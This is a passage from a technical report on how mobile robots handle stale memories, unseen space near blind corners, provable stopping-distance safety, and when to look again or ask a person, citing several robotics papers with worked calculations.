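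Any rule that discards all eight memories of removed objects can keep at most five of the valid ones, because the three chair histories are identical. LCOM and PBD-AG do no better here than a rule that counts to six.

The two PBD-AG results probably reflect the same policy, with the final probability falling below the removal limit in one case and above it in the other. With the published settings, six misses lower a starting probability of 0.90 to 0.119, just under the limit of 0.12. They lower a starting probability of 0.95 only to 0.22. A small change in the starting probability, which the designer has to guess, therefore reverses the outcome for every removed object.

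LCOM gave the same result for all four starting probabilities tested. Starting from 0.95, six misses lowered the estimated probability that the chair was there to 0.029, whether or not it was there. Treating the misses as independent, with the overall miss rate of 1 in 3, would give a similar figure, 0.025. Using the chair's own miss rate would give 0.63, or 0.93 if the last five misses only repeated the first.

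More varied evidence did not help much. A rule that counted only misses from viewpoints at least half a metre or 20 degrees apart discarded the memory in all 48 replayed histories with the object removed. It also wrongly discarded the memory in 18 of the 48 histories with the object present, all involving the blue chair. Rewording the request without changing which object it described corrected none of these 18 errors. Given an earlier picture of the target next to the current one, the VLM failed to match them in all 12 comparisons with the target present.

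People could see the chair in the images, so the failure is specific to this VLM and these cameras. A depth measurement might show whether the chair was gone or just unrecognised, because a removed chair leaves empty space. Spot could not make that check because its memory stored where the robot had stood when it saw the chair, not where the chair was. The kitchen robot has an advantage because it needs a flat surface under the glass, and it can check for one with a depth camera even if the recognition model doesn't recognise the counter.

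### Withdrawing a memory without declaring the object gone

The Pennsylvania team's software therefore uses failures to see an object only to decide whether the memory of it should still guide navigation, not to determine whether the object is gone.

A confirmed memory starts as "active", which means the robot can drive to the remembered place. If a check there fails, the memory becomes "suspect" and the robot can no longer use it to set a destination. Another failed check from a sufficiently different viewpoint makes the memory "dormant", which records that it still lacks support. Failed checks within 15 cm and 7.5 degrees of each other count as one, and a new failed check must be at least 50 cm or 20 degrees away to count separately. A new confirmed sighting makes the memory active again.

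This stops the robot from repeatedly driving back to a place where it has already failed to find the object, and from recording the object as missing on weak evidence. It does not make the VLM any better at recognising the blue chair, and it may lengthen a search for an object that never moved. That is a reasonable trade-off for a search, where a mistake usually just wastes time, but it would be a poor reason to treat the chair's location as clear floor.

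To test the rule, the researchers removed the red stool, had Spot search for it once without success, and then started new searches from three positions. A version of the software that kept no record of the failed check chose the stool's old location all three times. The version with the new rule sent the robot towards unexplored areas instead.

All three searches shared the same failed check, so they are not independent trials. Each ended as soon as the software chose a destination. An operator drove Spot over longer distances in the experiments that required travel. The study covered four targets in one indoor workspace and did not measure whether the rule reduced search time or distance.

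In a separate trial, the team put the stool back. Spot started towards the remembered location, and the VLM recognised the stool on the way, which created a new confirmed memory. But the old memory was already active in that trial, so the study did not test whether seeing an object can reactivate a dormant memory.

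## Moving through space the robot has not seen

A robot that fails to find a chair may still have to drive across the floor where the chair stood. It then needs information about which parts of the floor are clear, regardless of what the obstacles are. Many mobile robots store this information in an occupancy grid, also called an occupancy map, which records the probability that each cell is occupied.

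*Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping* (İşleyen, van de Molengraft and Arslan, 2025) describes the usual way to turn these probabilities into three values. A cell is free if its probability is at or below a low threshold, p_free, occupied if it is at or above a higher threshold, p_occ, and unknown if it is between the two. The planner then shrinks the free area by the robot's radius, so any path it finds has room for the whole body.

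A cell that no sensor has observed keeps its initial probability, which normally lies between the thresholds. A cell with conflicting readings can also end up in that range. Either way, the robot lacks adequate evidence that the floor is clear. When the warehouse robot turned into the side aisle, the cells under the ladder were unknown, and its planner treated them as free.

### How unknown floor becomes free floor

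A badly chosen threshold alone can make a robot treat unobserved space as free. If a designer gives every cell a starting occupancy probability of 0.3 and sets p_free to 0.35, every unobserved cell counts as free before the robot has moved.

The planner can also lose the distinction between unknown space and space known to be free or occupied. *An Open-Source System for Vision-Based Micro-Aerial Vehicle Mapping, Planning, and Flight* (Oleynikova, Lanegger and colleagues, 2018) describes a drone that keeps two maps of the same building. The first records surfaces from the depth camera. The second is computed from the first and stores the distance to the nearest obstacle. A route planner that uses the first map treats unknown space as free, while one that uses the second treats it as occupied. Someone judging such a robot therefore has to check which map each planner uses.

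Sensors can also make occupied space look free. If a laser scanner gets no echo, there may be nothing within its range, or the beam may have hit a surface that returned too little light. A black cabinet can absorb most of the beam, and a glass door can let it through to the wall behind. If the mapping software clears every cell along such a beam, the map shows free floor where the cabinet or door stands. This is worse than leaving the cells unknown, because the map then records them as observed to be empty.

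A map may also mark a cell as free only because the robot saw it clear earlier and has not checked it since. İşleyen and colleagues assume that the free part of their map only grows, and their design depends on this assumption. It is sound in their setting, where nothing else moves and a motion-capture system tracks the robot's position. In a warehouse, a cell that the robot saw clear at 9:00 would still be marked free at 15:00, even if a ladder now stood there.

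One possible remedy is to apply the survival curves used for objects to free space. If someone leaves an obstacle on a given stretch of aisle every 8 hours on average, the chance that it is still clear falls to 0.80 after about 1 hour 47 minutes. With p_free at 0.20, the cells in that stretch should then return to unknown unless the robot has looked again.

### Free or occupied by default

Many collision-avoidance planners treat unknown space as free and recompute the path many times a second, so that the robot can swerve when an obstacle comes into view. Oleynikova and colleagues call this "inherently unsafe", though they grant that it works well where obstacles are sparse or the sensors cover most of the surroundings. Their drone's camera has a narrow field of view, and the drone is meant for cluttered places such as earthquake-damaged buildings and industrial sites, so they treat unknown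 space as occupied. Fast replanning would not have saved the warehouse robot, because it was already too close to stop when the ladder came into view.

Treating unknown space as occupied can leave a robot unable to move. At take-off, a drone's camera has not yet seen the space the drone fills, so the map shows the drone inside an obstacle. If the camera's view is very narrow, the strip it confirms as free ahead may never be wide enough for the drone.

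Oleynikova and colleagues handle unknown space with two spheres around the drone. Inside a small sphere, only slightly larger than the drone, the software sets unknown space to free. In the rest of a larger sphere, roughly as wide as the area it plans in, it sets unknown space to occupied. It marks these values as "hallucinated" to distinguish them from measurements, and overwrites them once real measurements arrive. The assumption of free space can still be wrong. If someone pushed a toy against a household robot's wheels while the robot was switched off, the toy would lie inside the small sphere, where the software assumes unknown space is free.

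A robot can follow one rule for unseen space when it plans a route and another when it moves. In the drone system, the long-range planner can treat unknown space as free, as long as the short-range planner treats it as occupied and checks each stretch before the drone flies it. Similarly, the warehouse robot could assume that the aisle leads to the loading bay when it chooses a route, but drive only onto floor it has seen to be clear.

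### How much clear floor a given speed needs

Oleynikova and colleagues' drone always plans to stop in space it knows to be free. For any robot, this rule sets a speed limit. Let v be the robot's speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, a the braking deceleration and d the length of clear floor the robot can see ahead. During the delay the robot travels v·τ, and while braking it travels v²/(2a). Both distances have to fit into d:

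v·τ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

which gives a top speed of

v = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ

If the warehouse robot can see 1.5 m into the aisle, brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts in 0.2 seconds, it can travel at up to 1.54 m/s and still stop within the distance it can see. At 2 m/s it would need 2.4 m to stop, and it would hit a ladder 1.5 m away at 1.34 m/s.

Here, d is the distance to the edge of the floor area that the robot has seen to be free. That edge may be much closer than the nearest obstacle on the robot's map.

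A ladder stays where it is, but a person may walk towards the robot while it brakes. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, derive the condition for an obstacle that moves at up to a speed V. Stopping takes the robot τ + v/a seconds, and in that time the obstacle can cover V times as many metres. If the robot does not accelerate during the delay, their condition becomes

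v·τ + v²/(2a) + V·(τ + v/a) ≤ d

Here d is the distance to the nearest place where someone could be hidden. If a person may step out at 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, the limit falls from 1.54 to 0.57 m/s. Safety standards base separation distances on the same quantities.

| Distance to the edge of what the robot can see | Top speed if hidden obstacles stand still | Top speed if a hidden person may approach at 1.6 m/s |
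|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.82 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.54 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| 3 m | 2.26 m/s | 1.13 m/s |
| 5 m | 2.97 m/s | 1.75 m/s |

The robot may also be speeding up when the person appears. Mitsch and colleagues allow for this in their full formula. If the robot accelerates at 1 m/s² during the delay, the limits at 1.5 m fall to 1.35 and 0.37 m/s. Braking harder, at 2 m/s², raises the 0.57 m/s limit to 0.95 m/s, though a robot carrying a full glass may not be able to brake that hard.

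### A hidden person at every edge

These formulas assume the person walks straight at the robot. A robot that can steer has other ways to stay safe, but to use them, its planner must calculate where a hidden person could be at each future moment.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes software that accounts for traffic a car cannot see. The software places an imaginary vehicle at each critical edge of the car's field of view, gives it a range of possible positions, headings and speeds, and computes all the road that vehicle could reach. The car follows its intended path only if it will still have a collision-free emergency manoeuvre at the next planning step. Otherwise it carries out the emergency manoeuvre that the software verified one step earlier.

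*OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to robots in places without lanes or traffic rules. Its planner uses model predictive control, in which the software plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, then plans again from new sensor data.

1. The software compares neighbouring distance readings in the laser scan. A large jump between two readings means that a near surface is hiding something, and the line of sight through the two points marks the edge of the hidden area.
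2. It assumes that a person may be standing anywhere on that edge, ready to move in any direction at up to a fixed top speed.
3. It draws a capsule, a rectangle with rounded ends, around the edge and enlarges it for each later step by the distance the person could cover. At 0.5 m/s and 0.1 seconds per step, the capsule grows by 5 cm a step.
4. It plans a path on which the robot, at every step, keeps a minimum distance from the capsule for that step.
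5. It requires the plan to end with the robot at a standstill.

The planned stop makes a guarantee possible. A new scan can rule out some of the places where a person might be, but it cannot add places outside the earlier capsules. The rest of the old plan therefore stays valid, and the robot can extend it by standing still. In normal driving the robot rarely stops, because a new plan replaces the old one before the robot reaches the stop.

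The one exception to the guarantee is that a capsule may reach the robot if the robot is stationary by then. Firoozi and colleagues argue that a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car is at fault and is unlikely to suffer a major injury.

In simulation, a planner that ignored hidden areas cut close to a corner, while OA-MPC, which accounts for them, took a wider turn. When the researchers raised the assumed speed of hidden people from 0.3 to 0.6 m/s, the robot kept further away from the hidden areas. An OA-MPC planning cycle took 0.037 seconds on average, compared with 0.023 for the simpler planner. The researchers also sent a small wheeled TurtleBot round a corner while a second moving agent approached from the other side. The two collided when the TurtleBot used the simpler planner but got past each other when it used OA-MPC.

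Firoozi and colleagues report individual runs but no success rate, so their trials demonstrate the method but don't measure how often it works. In simulation, they also assumed that hidden people moved at well below walking pace. Their robot model lets the controller set the speed directly, with a penalty for abrupt changes instead of a braking limit. A loaded warehouse robot can't stop within one planning step, so its builder would have to add the braking distance to the model, which the general method allows.

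### Filtering another planner's commands

OA-MPC replaces the robot's planner. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, propose a filter that sits between an existing planner and the motors and alters a command only if the robot would otherwise lose its way out. The letters stand for control barrier function, a measure h of the robot's safety margin that stays at or above zero as long as the robot is safe. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

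dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) shrinks to zero as h does. The robot may use up its margin quickly while the margin is large, but only slowly when little is left.

The filter measures the margin along a backup manoeuvre rather than using only the distance to the hidden area, because a fast robot a metre away may be unable to stop.

1. It encloses each hidden area in a polygon.
2. For a moment s seconds ahead, it moves each side of the polygon outwards by r + V·s. V is the top speed of a hidden obstacle, and r allows for the size of the robot and the obstacle and for measurement error.
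3. It simulates the backup manoeuvre, which in the tests steers away from the nearest hidden areas. The robot has to stay outside the growing polygons throughout and finish in a state from which the same manoeuvre can keep it safe.
4. Among the commands that preserve this way out, it selects the one closest to the planner's own.

The backup manoeuvre always meets the conditions, so the filter can find an acceptable command as long as a way out exists. Kim and colleagues prove that the robot then avoids every hidden obstacle that moves no faster than the assumed speed. The proof holds only if the robot still has a way out after each new observation, which may change the polygons abruptly.

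The researchers tested the filter in a simulated 30 m square with two types of robot, both with a top speed of 1 m/s. One type could accelerate and brake at no more than 1 m/s² along each axis, and the other could change speed instantly but turned slowly. The software assumed that hidden obstacles moved at up to 1 m/s. For each robot type and number of obstacles, the researchers ran 100 random scenarios and repeated each one with five other methods. A run succeeded if the robot completed its route without a collision and the controller always found an acceptable command.

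OcclusionCBF had the highest success rate in every condition among the methods that enforced all their constraints. In the most crowded scenarios, it succeeded in 70% of runs with the first type of robot (50 moving obstacles) and 86% with the second (30 moving obstacles). It took 1.6 to 4.5 milliseconds per command, compared with 69 to 187 for OA-MPC. The tests put OA-MPC at a disadvantage because its original version assumes that whatever blocks the view stands still, and here those obstacles moved too.

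The method failed in 30% and 14% of the crowded runs despite its proof, either because the proof's conditions did not always hold or because the failures involved obstacles already in view, which the proof doesn't cover. The working version also checks the backup manoeuvre only at selected moments, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that violations could occur in between. When they relaxed the condition on where the manoeuvre ends, the first type of robot succeeded more often in the denser scenarios, but the guarantee no longer applied.

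In another test of OcclusionCBF, two TurtleBots approached a crossing where a wall hid them from each other. A filter that considered only visible obstacles reacted too late, and the robots collided. With OcclusionCBF, one robot steered away from the hidden area before the other came into view, and it reached its goal.

### When caution stops the robot

The obvious objection is that a robot that expects someone behind every corner will crawl or stop. Under the formula for a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, a robot within 0.32 m of a blind corner is not allowed to move, because the person could cover that distance before the brakes act. A robot that drives close to the racks would reach this limit at every aisle. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments*, criticise OA-MPC's paths as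 overly conservative for the same reason.

Slowing down can enlarge the area a robot has to avoid. Zheng and colleagues expand each risk area according to how long the robot will take to reach it. If the robot is 2 m away and moving at 1.8 m/s, a hidden obstacle moving at 1 m/s can cover 1.1 m before the robot arrives. If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s, the obstacle can cover 4 m.

Assuming that hidden people move more slowly shrinks these areas, but the assumed speed is itself a belief about someone the robot has not seen. With 1.5 m visible, the 1.6 m/s assumption allows the robot to enter the aisle at 0.57 m/s. If a worker then runs out at 3 m/s, the worker covers 2.3 m in the 0.77 seconds the robot needs to stop, so they collide while the robot is still moving. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest assuming that hidden vehicles may exceed the speed limit by, for example, 10%. They also ignore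 lanes whose vehicles would have to give way. A warehouse with one-way aisles and enforced speed limits could use similar assumptions, but only if people follow its traffic rules.

A robot can drive faster if it weighs the risk of a hidden person by its probability than if it treats every blind corner as dangerous. But even if someone is behind the corner on only one turn in 1,000, a robot that makes 500 such turns a day will meet someone every two days on average. Zheng and colleagues point out that reliable probabilities are hard to get in cluttered places without the regular structure of a road. Orzechowski and colleagues would rather prove safety first and improve comfort and traffic flow later, and they accept more conservative driving in the early years.

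Zheng and colleagues compute three plans at once so that the robot doesn't have to rely on a single assumption about hidden obstacles. The first plan leaves them out, the second allows for obstacles moving at up to 0.5 m/s, and the third allows for speeds up to 1 m/s. All three begin with the same two seconds of motion, and the robot carries out only the start of that shared part before planning again. This way, it keeps the cautious plan available until it can see the hidden area, and can then switch smoothly to the fast one.

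Zheng and colleagues compared the planners in a simulation with hidden blocks that moved at 0.6 to 1 m/s. The planner that ignored the hidden areas collided. The one that used only the worst case avoided a collision but swerved hard, with a peak sideways acceleration of 7.56 m/s², compared with 3.65 m/s² for the three-plan version. When the shared part of the plans lasted five seconds, the peak rose to 5.28 m/s² because the robot committed for too long. The three-plan version moved more smoothly, but the paper does not report travel times, so the comparison does not show whether it arrived sooner.

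The robot can often reduce the problem by taking a path that lets it see round the corner earlier. Suppose it is driving along a row of racks towards a 2 m wide aisle and is 1 m short of the corner. If it is 0.5 m from the racks, it can see 1 m into the aisle along the far side, and if it is 1.5 m from them, it can see 3 m. The corner, which is the nearest place where someone could be hidden, is then 1.8 m away instead of 1.1 m, so the speed limit rises from 0.40 to 0.69 m/s. OA-MPC has no explicit goal of seeing more, but its wide turns have this effect. Swinging out takes extra time and space, and a hallway at home may be too narrow for it.

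### At rest in any collision

OA-MPC's exception for stopped robots is a version of passive safety, which allows a robot to be in a collision only while it is stopped. No one can promise more without assumptions about other people, because a person can walk into a stationary robot. Mitsch and colleagues use a theorem prover, a program that constructs formal proofs, to prove several forms of safety for a robot that matches their model. These forms differ in what they require of the robot and of everyone else.

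| Form | What the robot ensures | What it assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a stationary obstacle. | Obstacles never move. |
| Passive safety | It is at rest in any collision. | Nobody exceeds a known speed. |
| Passive friendly safety | It also stops far enough away for others to stop. | Others also react within a known time and brake at a known minimum rate. |
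| Passive orientation safety | It is at rest in any collision with something it could see when it chose its path, and it can stop within the area it saw. | Nobody exceeds a known speed, and whoever comes from outside that area avoids the robot. |

Passive safety relies on people and vehicles to avoid hitting a robot that has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues warn that a passively safe robot can still "go kamikaze" by stopping where an approaching person or vehicle no longer has room to avoid it. A robot that stops just inside an aisle in front of a worker with a loaded trolley counts as passively safe even if the trolley hits it.

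Passive friendly safety leaves the trolley room to stop, but it requires the robot to see much farther ahead. If the worker walks at 1.6 m/s, takes half a second to react and slows at 2 m/s², stopping takes another 1.44 m. With the 0.2-second delay included, the robot would have to see 1.76 m of clear floor before it could move at all, so it could not enter an aisle with only 1.5 m visible. With 3 m visible, its speed limit would be 0.59 m/s instead of 1.13 m/s.

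The definition also covers only driving. The forklift in Washington State crushed the dock coordinator to death by lowering its forks, and a household robot can drop a pan of hot water while its wheels are still. For a machine with an arm or forks, "at rest" has to mean that those parts and whatever they hold are still too.

Passive orientation safety gives other people more of the responsibility for avoiding collisions. Mitsch and colleagues intend it for structured spaces, such as roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is heading and what it can see. Under this definition, a warehouse worker who walked out from behind a rack into the robot's side would be at fault. At home, a small child would be responsible for knowing where the robot's sensors point.

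## Deciding whether to act, look again or ask

A robot that slows down at every blind corner loses a little time on each turn to avoid a rare collision. Looking again before letting go of a glass involves the same trade-off, and a short calculation shows when the second look is worth the time.

Let p be the probability that a belief is false, C the cost of acting on it if it is false, and c the cost of a look, all in the same unit, such as seconds of someone's time. A robot that acts at once loses pC on average. A robot that looks first loses c but avoids the error, provided the look always reveals the truth. Looking therefore pays when c is less than pC, or

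p > c/C

If a broken glass costs as much as 20 looks, the robot should look whenever the probability of error exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

The probability that an object has moved grows with time, so the threshold gives every sighting an expiry time. For an object with a mean stay of m and an exponential survival curve, a sighting expires after

t = −m × ln(1 − c/C)

Suppose the household robot is about to put the glass on a serving trolley that stays in one place for 8 hours on average. If losing the glass would be as bad as having to look 20 times, the last sighting of the trolley expires after about 25 minutes. The table gives the expiry times for other surfaces and losses.

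| Surface | Error costs 20 looks | Error costs 400 looks | Error costs 10,000 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, mean stay 8 hours | 25 minutes | 72 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Wheeled island, mean stay 3.5 days | 4.3 hours | 13 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Wheeled island, mean stay 33 days | 41 hours | 2 hours | 5 minutes |

Counting a broken glass as equivalent to 20 looks is probably too low. If a look with the wrist camera takes three seconds, 20 looks take one minute, and clearing splinters off a kitchen floor takes much longer. If the cleanup takes someone 20 minutes, the broken glass is equivalent to 400 looks. A robot that photographed the 3.5-day island at 10:00 should then look again before letting go at 10:25. With the 20-look estimate, it could rely on the photograph until after 14:00. When c/C is small, the expiry time is close to m × c/C, so a tenfold error in m, c or C makes the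 expiry time wrong by a factor of about ten.

The warehouse robot has not seen the side aisle, so it has no earlier sighting that could go out of date. For this robot, p is the chance that something is standing in an aisle of that kind, and looking means losing the time it takes to slow down for the turn. If one such aisle in 50 has an obstacle in it, slowing down is worthwhile as long as a collision is worse than the delay from 50 slow turns, which it almost certainly is.

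### Unreliable looks and irreversible actions

The simple rule assumes that a look is always right and that the robot can deal with a moved counter for free. Let d be the chance that a look exposes a false belief, f the chance that it raises a false alarm about a true one, and r the cost of responding to an alarm, for example by finding another surface. Looking first now costs, on average,

c + p × [(1 − d)C + d × r] + (1 − p) × f × r

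This is less than pC when

p > (c + f × r) / (d × (C − r) + f × r)

Suppose losing a glass is 20 times as bad as having to take a look, and having to find another surface is 3 times as bad. Suppose also that the look exposes 90% of false beliefs and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. The threshold for looking then rises from 5% to 8.3%, and the robot can rely on its sighting of the trolley for 42 minutes instead of 25. The robot accepts more risk only because looking is less worthwhile, not because the trolley is less likely to have moved. An unreliable camera is therefore a good reason to add a different check, such as a force sensor.

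Looking is useless when no result would change what the robot does. Suppose p is 5% and the robot's detector misses a surface in plain view two times in three, like the one that missed the blue chair. If it reports no surface, p rises only to 7.3%. The expected loss from letting go is then equivalent to 1.5 looks, less than the 3 looks it would take to find another surface, so the robot should let go whatever the detector reports.

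C depends partly on whether the robot can undo the action. If the island has moved, driving to its old position wastes a short trip. If that trip takes as long as 2 looks, the threshold for driving is 50%, compared with 5% or less for letting go of the glass.

Reversible actions also often supply the missing evidence. Driving to the kitchen brings the island into view. Lowering the glass slowly until a force sensor registers contact tests for a surface, and the robot can still lift the glass if it finds none. Opening the gripper also reveals whether there was a surface, but too late to prevent a drop. It therefore makes sense to delay the irreversible step until the robot has taken the easy reversible ones.

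The rule also requires a designer to quantify how bad every error would be, which is awkward if the error could injure someone. For actions that carry this risk, the designer can instead set a maximum value of p that applies regardless of how much time the robot could save by exceeding it.

### Looking as a step in the plan

The threshold applies to one belief and one look, but a task depends on many beliefs, and the robot may have to drive somewhere or move an obstacle before it can look. Belief-space planning handles this by planning looks along with the robot's other actions. The planner predicts both the state of the room and what the robot will know after each step.

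Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's *Unifying Perception, Estimation and Action for Mobile Manipulation via Belief Space Planning* describes a planner that works backwards from the goal. Before the robot can pick up a cup, it must know the cup's position to within a distance δ with probability above 1 − ε. Its gripper must be empty, and it must have observed that its arm's path is clear. If the robot doesn't know the position well enough, the planner searches for an action that would provide this knowledge and finds Look. Look also has conditions, such as the robot standing where its camera can see the cup, and the planner adds steps to meet them.

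The planner can also work out how many looks the robot needs. If the robot's uncertainty about a position has variance σ² and the camera's error has variance σₒ², one look reduces the uncertainty to

σ² × σₒ² / (σ² + σₒ²)

Suppose the household robot must locate the counter's edge to within 3 cm with 95% probability. Its initial estimate has a standard deviation of 4 cm, and each camera measurement has a standard deviation of 2 cm. The chance that its estimate is within 3 cm is 55% at first, 91% after one look and 98% after two, so the planner schedules two looks. The 98% figure holds only if the two camera errors are independent and nobody moves the counter between looks.

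Requiring 95% confidence before acting treats an error as 20 times as bad as another look. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez want the robot's confidence to be accurate enough for it to weigh driving through a door against looking at the door again, but the actions they define use fixed limits for ε and don't weigh the consequences. A builder who adopts their scheme would have to set each limit according to how serious that particular error would be.

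Their planner applies a looser standard to looking than to moving. It can plan a look through space that no sensor has observed, as long as nothing is known to block the view. The robot may move its arm or base only through observed space, and the software that computes the final motion treats all other space as an obstacle. If unobserved space turns out to be blocked, a look through it is wasted, but a move through it could cause a collision. They also expect the record of observed space to go out of date quickly, so a robot that returns to a room should rebuild it.

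In a demonstration, a simulated PR2 had to place a small blue cup on a table in a room it had barely seen. It looked several times to check the space it would need, and found a large red object that was missing from its model and hid the cup. While inspecting the place where it planned to put the red object, it happened to see the cup. The paper reports only this example and gives no success rates.

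Handling an object can also be a better way to identify it than looking at it. *Searching for Physical Objects in Partially Known Environments*, by Nie, Wong and Kaelbling, describes a planner for searching cluttered cupboards with three actions: Move, Look and Remove. Looking gives an object's position correctly but may confuse its type. Removing the object identifies it for certain, because the robot can hold it up to its camera. The planner has to decide when the better information is worth the extra work. It assumes that only the robot changes the contents of the cupboards, so nothing the robot has learned can go stale.

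### Facts that never expire

Maintaining a probability for every fact takes a lot of modelling. Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing*, use a simpler record that marks each fact as true, false or unknown. A vision-language model fills in the record from camera images, and an ordinary planner combines looking with physical actions.

The planner can't predict what a look will show, so the software splits each look into two imaginary actions. For a closed drawer, one action reveals that the drawer is empty and the other reveals that it isn't. The planner picks the action that suits its goal and makes a new plan if the real look turns out differently.

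Zhao and colleagues tested the system on tasks built from real photographs, with ten runs per task. It succeeded in 80% of runs when it had to open a drawer and remove whatever was inside, and in 70% when it had to weigh sealed boxes to find the empty ones. Four other methods, including one in which GPT-4o planned directly from the images, succeeded in at most 10%. In a task where everything was visible from the start, one of these methods also succeeded every time but took about twice as many steps as necessary. The researchers also had a Spot robot inspect cups from above and throw away the empty ones, but only as a demonstration.

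These results show the value of recording what the robot doesn't know, but the system has no protection against stale beliefs. A known fact never becomes unknown again, and the planner can schedule a look only at an unknown fact. If the household robot recorded "counter clear" at 10:00, it could not plan a second look at 10:25, however bad it would be to break a glass. It would correct the entry only if the counter came into view for another reason. Marking every fact as unknown again when its expiry time passes could fix this. The planner would then schedule the second look without any other change to the method.

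### A guess can direct a search but not a grasp

In *TAMPAgent* (Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2026), what a robot may do with a belief depends on how it obtained that belief. A language model records guesses about where objects are and proposes plans, while separate tools measure positions and check each motion. Every belief about an object's location takes one of four forms.

| Form of the belief | Example | What the robot may do with it |
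|---|---|---|
| No information | The apple could be anywhere in the room. | Search |
| Guess in words | "Possibly in the refrigerator" | Search there first |
| Outline in a camera image | The apple's pixels, seen from across the room | Go closer and look again |
| Depth estimate from nearby | The apple's measured position and shape | Pick it up |

To put an object down, the robot also needs a depth estimate of whatever will support it. A household robot with this system could drive to the kitchen because it remembers a counter there, but it could not let go of the glass based on that memory alone. The software in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* makes a similar separation when it stops using a memory to set a destination but does not conclude that the object has gone.

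The definitions of picking and placing require a depth estimate but set no limit on how old it may be. The language model rewrites its description of the room at every step and could downgrade an old measurement to a guess, but the definitions don't require it to. If the 10:00 photograph included depth, it would still be the right kind of evidence at 10:25. A builder could prevent this by giving the estimate an expiry time or by requiring a new one immediately before each grasp or release.

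Mishra and colleagues compared TAMPAgent with two systems that used the same tools and the same language model, GPT-6 Astra. In Code as Policies, the model writes a program that calls the tools directly. In Graph as Policy, helper models write and review a graph of tool calls before the robot moves. In each of nine kitchen tasks, the simulated robot had to put an apple on a plate. Each system ran each task 20 times.

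TAMPAgent succeeded in 77.2% of runs, Graph as Policy in 61.1% and Code as Policies in 57.2%. All three succeeded every time the apple was in plain view. When it was in the refrigerator or behind a box, TAMPAgent found it in 27 of 40 runs, while the other two each found it in 19 of 40. TAMPAgent did better because it ranked several possible hiding places together.

Mishra and colleagues list the causes of failure for the five tasks that had an obstacle in the way, such as a cup or an open drawer.

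| 100 runs per system | Success | Dropped an object or wrecked the scene | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Graph as Policy | 56 | 11 | 33 |
| TAMPAgent | 75 | 9 | 16 |

Both systems that check a plan before the robot moves caused about half as many accidents as the one that doesn't. TAMPAgent's advantage over Graph as Policy came almost entirely from running out of time less often, and the difference between 9 and 11 accidents could easily be due to chance. None of the tasks involves a person moving things while the robot works, so the results don't show how well the depth requirement protects against stale beliefs.

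Most of TAMPAgent's remaining timeouts happened because it kept searching when it could have acted. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the language model weighing costs and risks without calibrated probabilities. Without a number for p, a system cannot apply the threshold c/C. Refusing to act can also leave a robot stuck. In a demonstration with a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, the robot picked up a toy dog that was blocking a can, but the run ended because the tools could not confirm a safe place to put the dog down.

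### Sharing out a limited number of looks

Between tasks, a robot can update its map of the home, but it cannot look at everything all the time. In *Memory for Attention*, Ghosh (2026) works out how often the robot should re-check each object.

Suppose an object moves at a rate λ and the robot looks at it every τ hours. When the last look is a hours old, the chance that the map entry is wrong is 1 − e^(−λa). Averaging this over the time between two looks gives the entry's staleness, the share of the time for which it is out of date:

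g = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

If a cup stays in one place for 8 hours on average, λ is 1/8 per hour. The entry is then wrong 37% of the time if the robot looks every 8 hours, and 12% of the time if it looks every 2 hours. When the object seldom moves between looks, the fraction of time the entry is wrong, g, is close to λτ/2, or λ/(2f), where f is the number of looks per hour.

Each object i also has an importance wᵢ, since an outdated entry for a fragile object costs more. The robot has a fixed total number of looks and should share them out so that the sum of wᵢλᵢ/(2fᵢ) is as small as possible. Increasing fᵢ slightly lowers the sum at a rate of wᵢλᵢ/(2fᵢ²). If that rate were higher for one object than for another, moving some looks to the first object would help, so under the best schedule it is the same for all of them. This requires

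fᵢ ∝ √(wᵢλᵢ)

If two objects move equally often but one is nine times as important, it should therefore get three times as many looks. Suppose a shelf for glasses is nine times as important as a shelf for cushions, people rearrange each about once a day, and the robot has 12 looks a day. It should give the glasses 9 looks and the cushions 3, for a weighted staleness of 0.67. Six looks each would give 0.83, and so would dividing the looks nine to one. The nine-to-one split is no better than an equal one because it spends too many looks on the glasses, which the robot already checks often.

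Ghosh tested the schedule in simulation on 951 movable objects, of which the robot could re-check 6% at each step. One version estimated how often each object moved from its category, and another adjusted this estimate according to how often the robot had found the object moved. Using this history reduced the weighted staleness by 6.5% when an object's category did not predict how often it moved, and by 1.7% when the category predicted this perfectly. Ghosh attributes the 1.7% to a flaw in the schedule, since individual histories provided no extra information in that case.

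A much simpler rule multiplies each entry's age by its importance and re-checks the entries with the highest results. The history-based schedule beat it by only 0.1% to 3.8%, and only when some objects were much more important than others. When all objects were equally important, so that the robot looked at the oldest entry, the simple rule won unless the categories were no guide. In a simulated fetching task where an outdated entry meant a wasted trip, the simple rule did about 4% better when the categories were a partial guide, and the two methods tied when they were no guide.

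Learning from history also requires the robot to detect the object reliably when it looks. From random viewpoints, the robot detected the object only 15% of the time, and the history-based schedule did 2.8% worse than the category guess. The movements in all these tests were simulated, so the gain in a real home is unknown. The simple rule is the sensible place to start because it needs only a timestamp and an importance rating for each object.

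Even the better schedules left roughly a quarter of the map out of date, weighted by importance. That is far above the 5% threshold for a glass worth 20 looks, so with this many looks available, the robot would still need to look just before letting go, even if it re-checked regularly.

### When to ask a person

Asking someone is another way to gather evidence, and the same rule applies, with c replaced by the burden of interrupting them. If a question is as burdensome as 5 looks and breaking a glass is as bad as 20, the robot should ask when the probability of error exceeds 25%. It should usually look first and ask only if the probability is still above 25% afterward.

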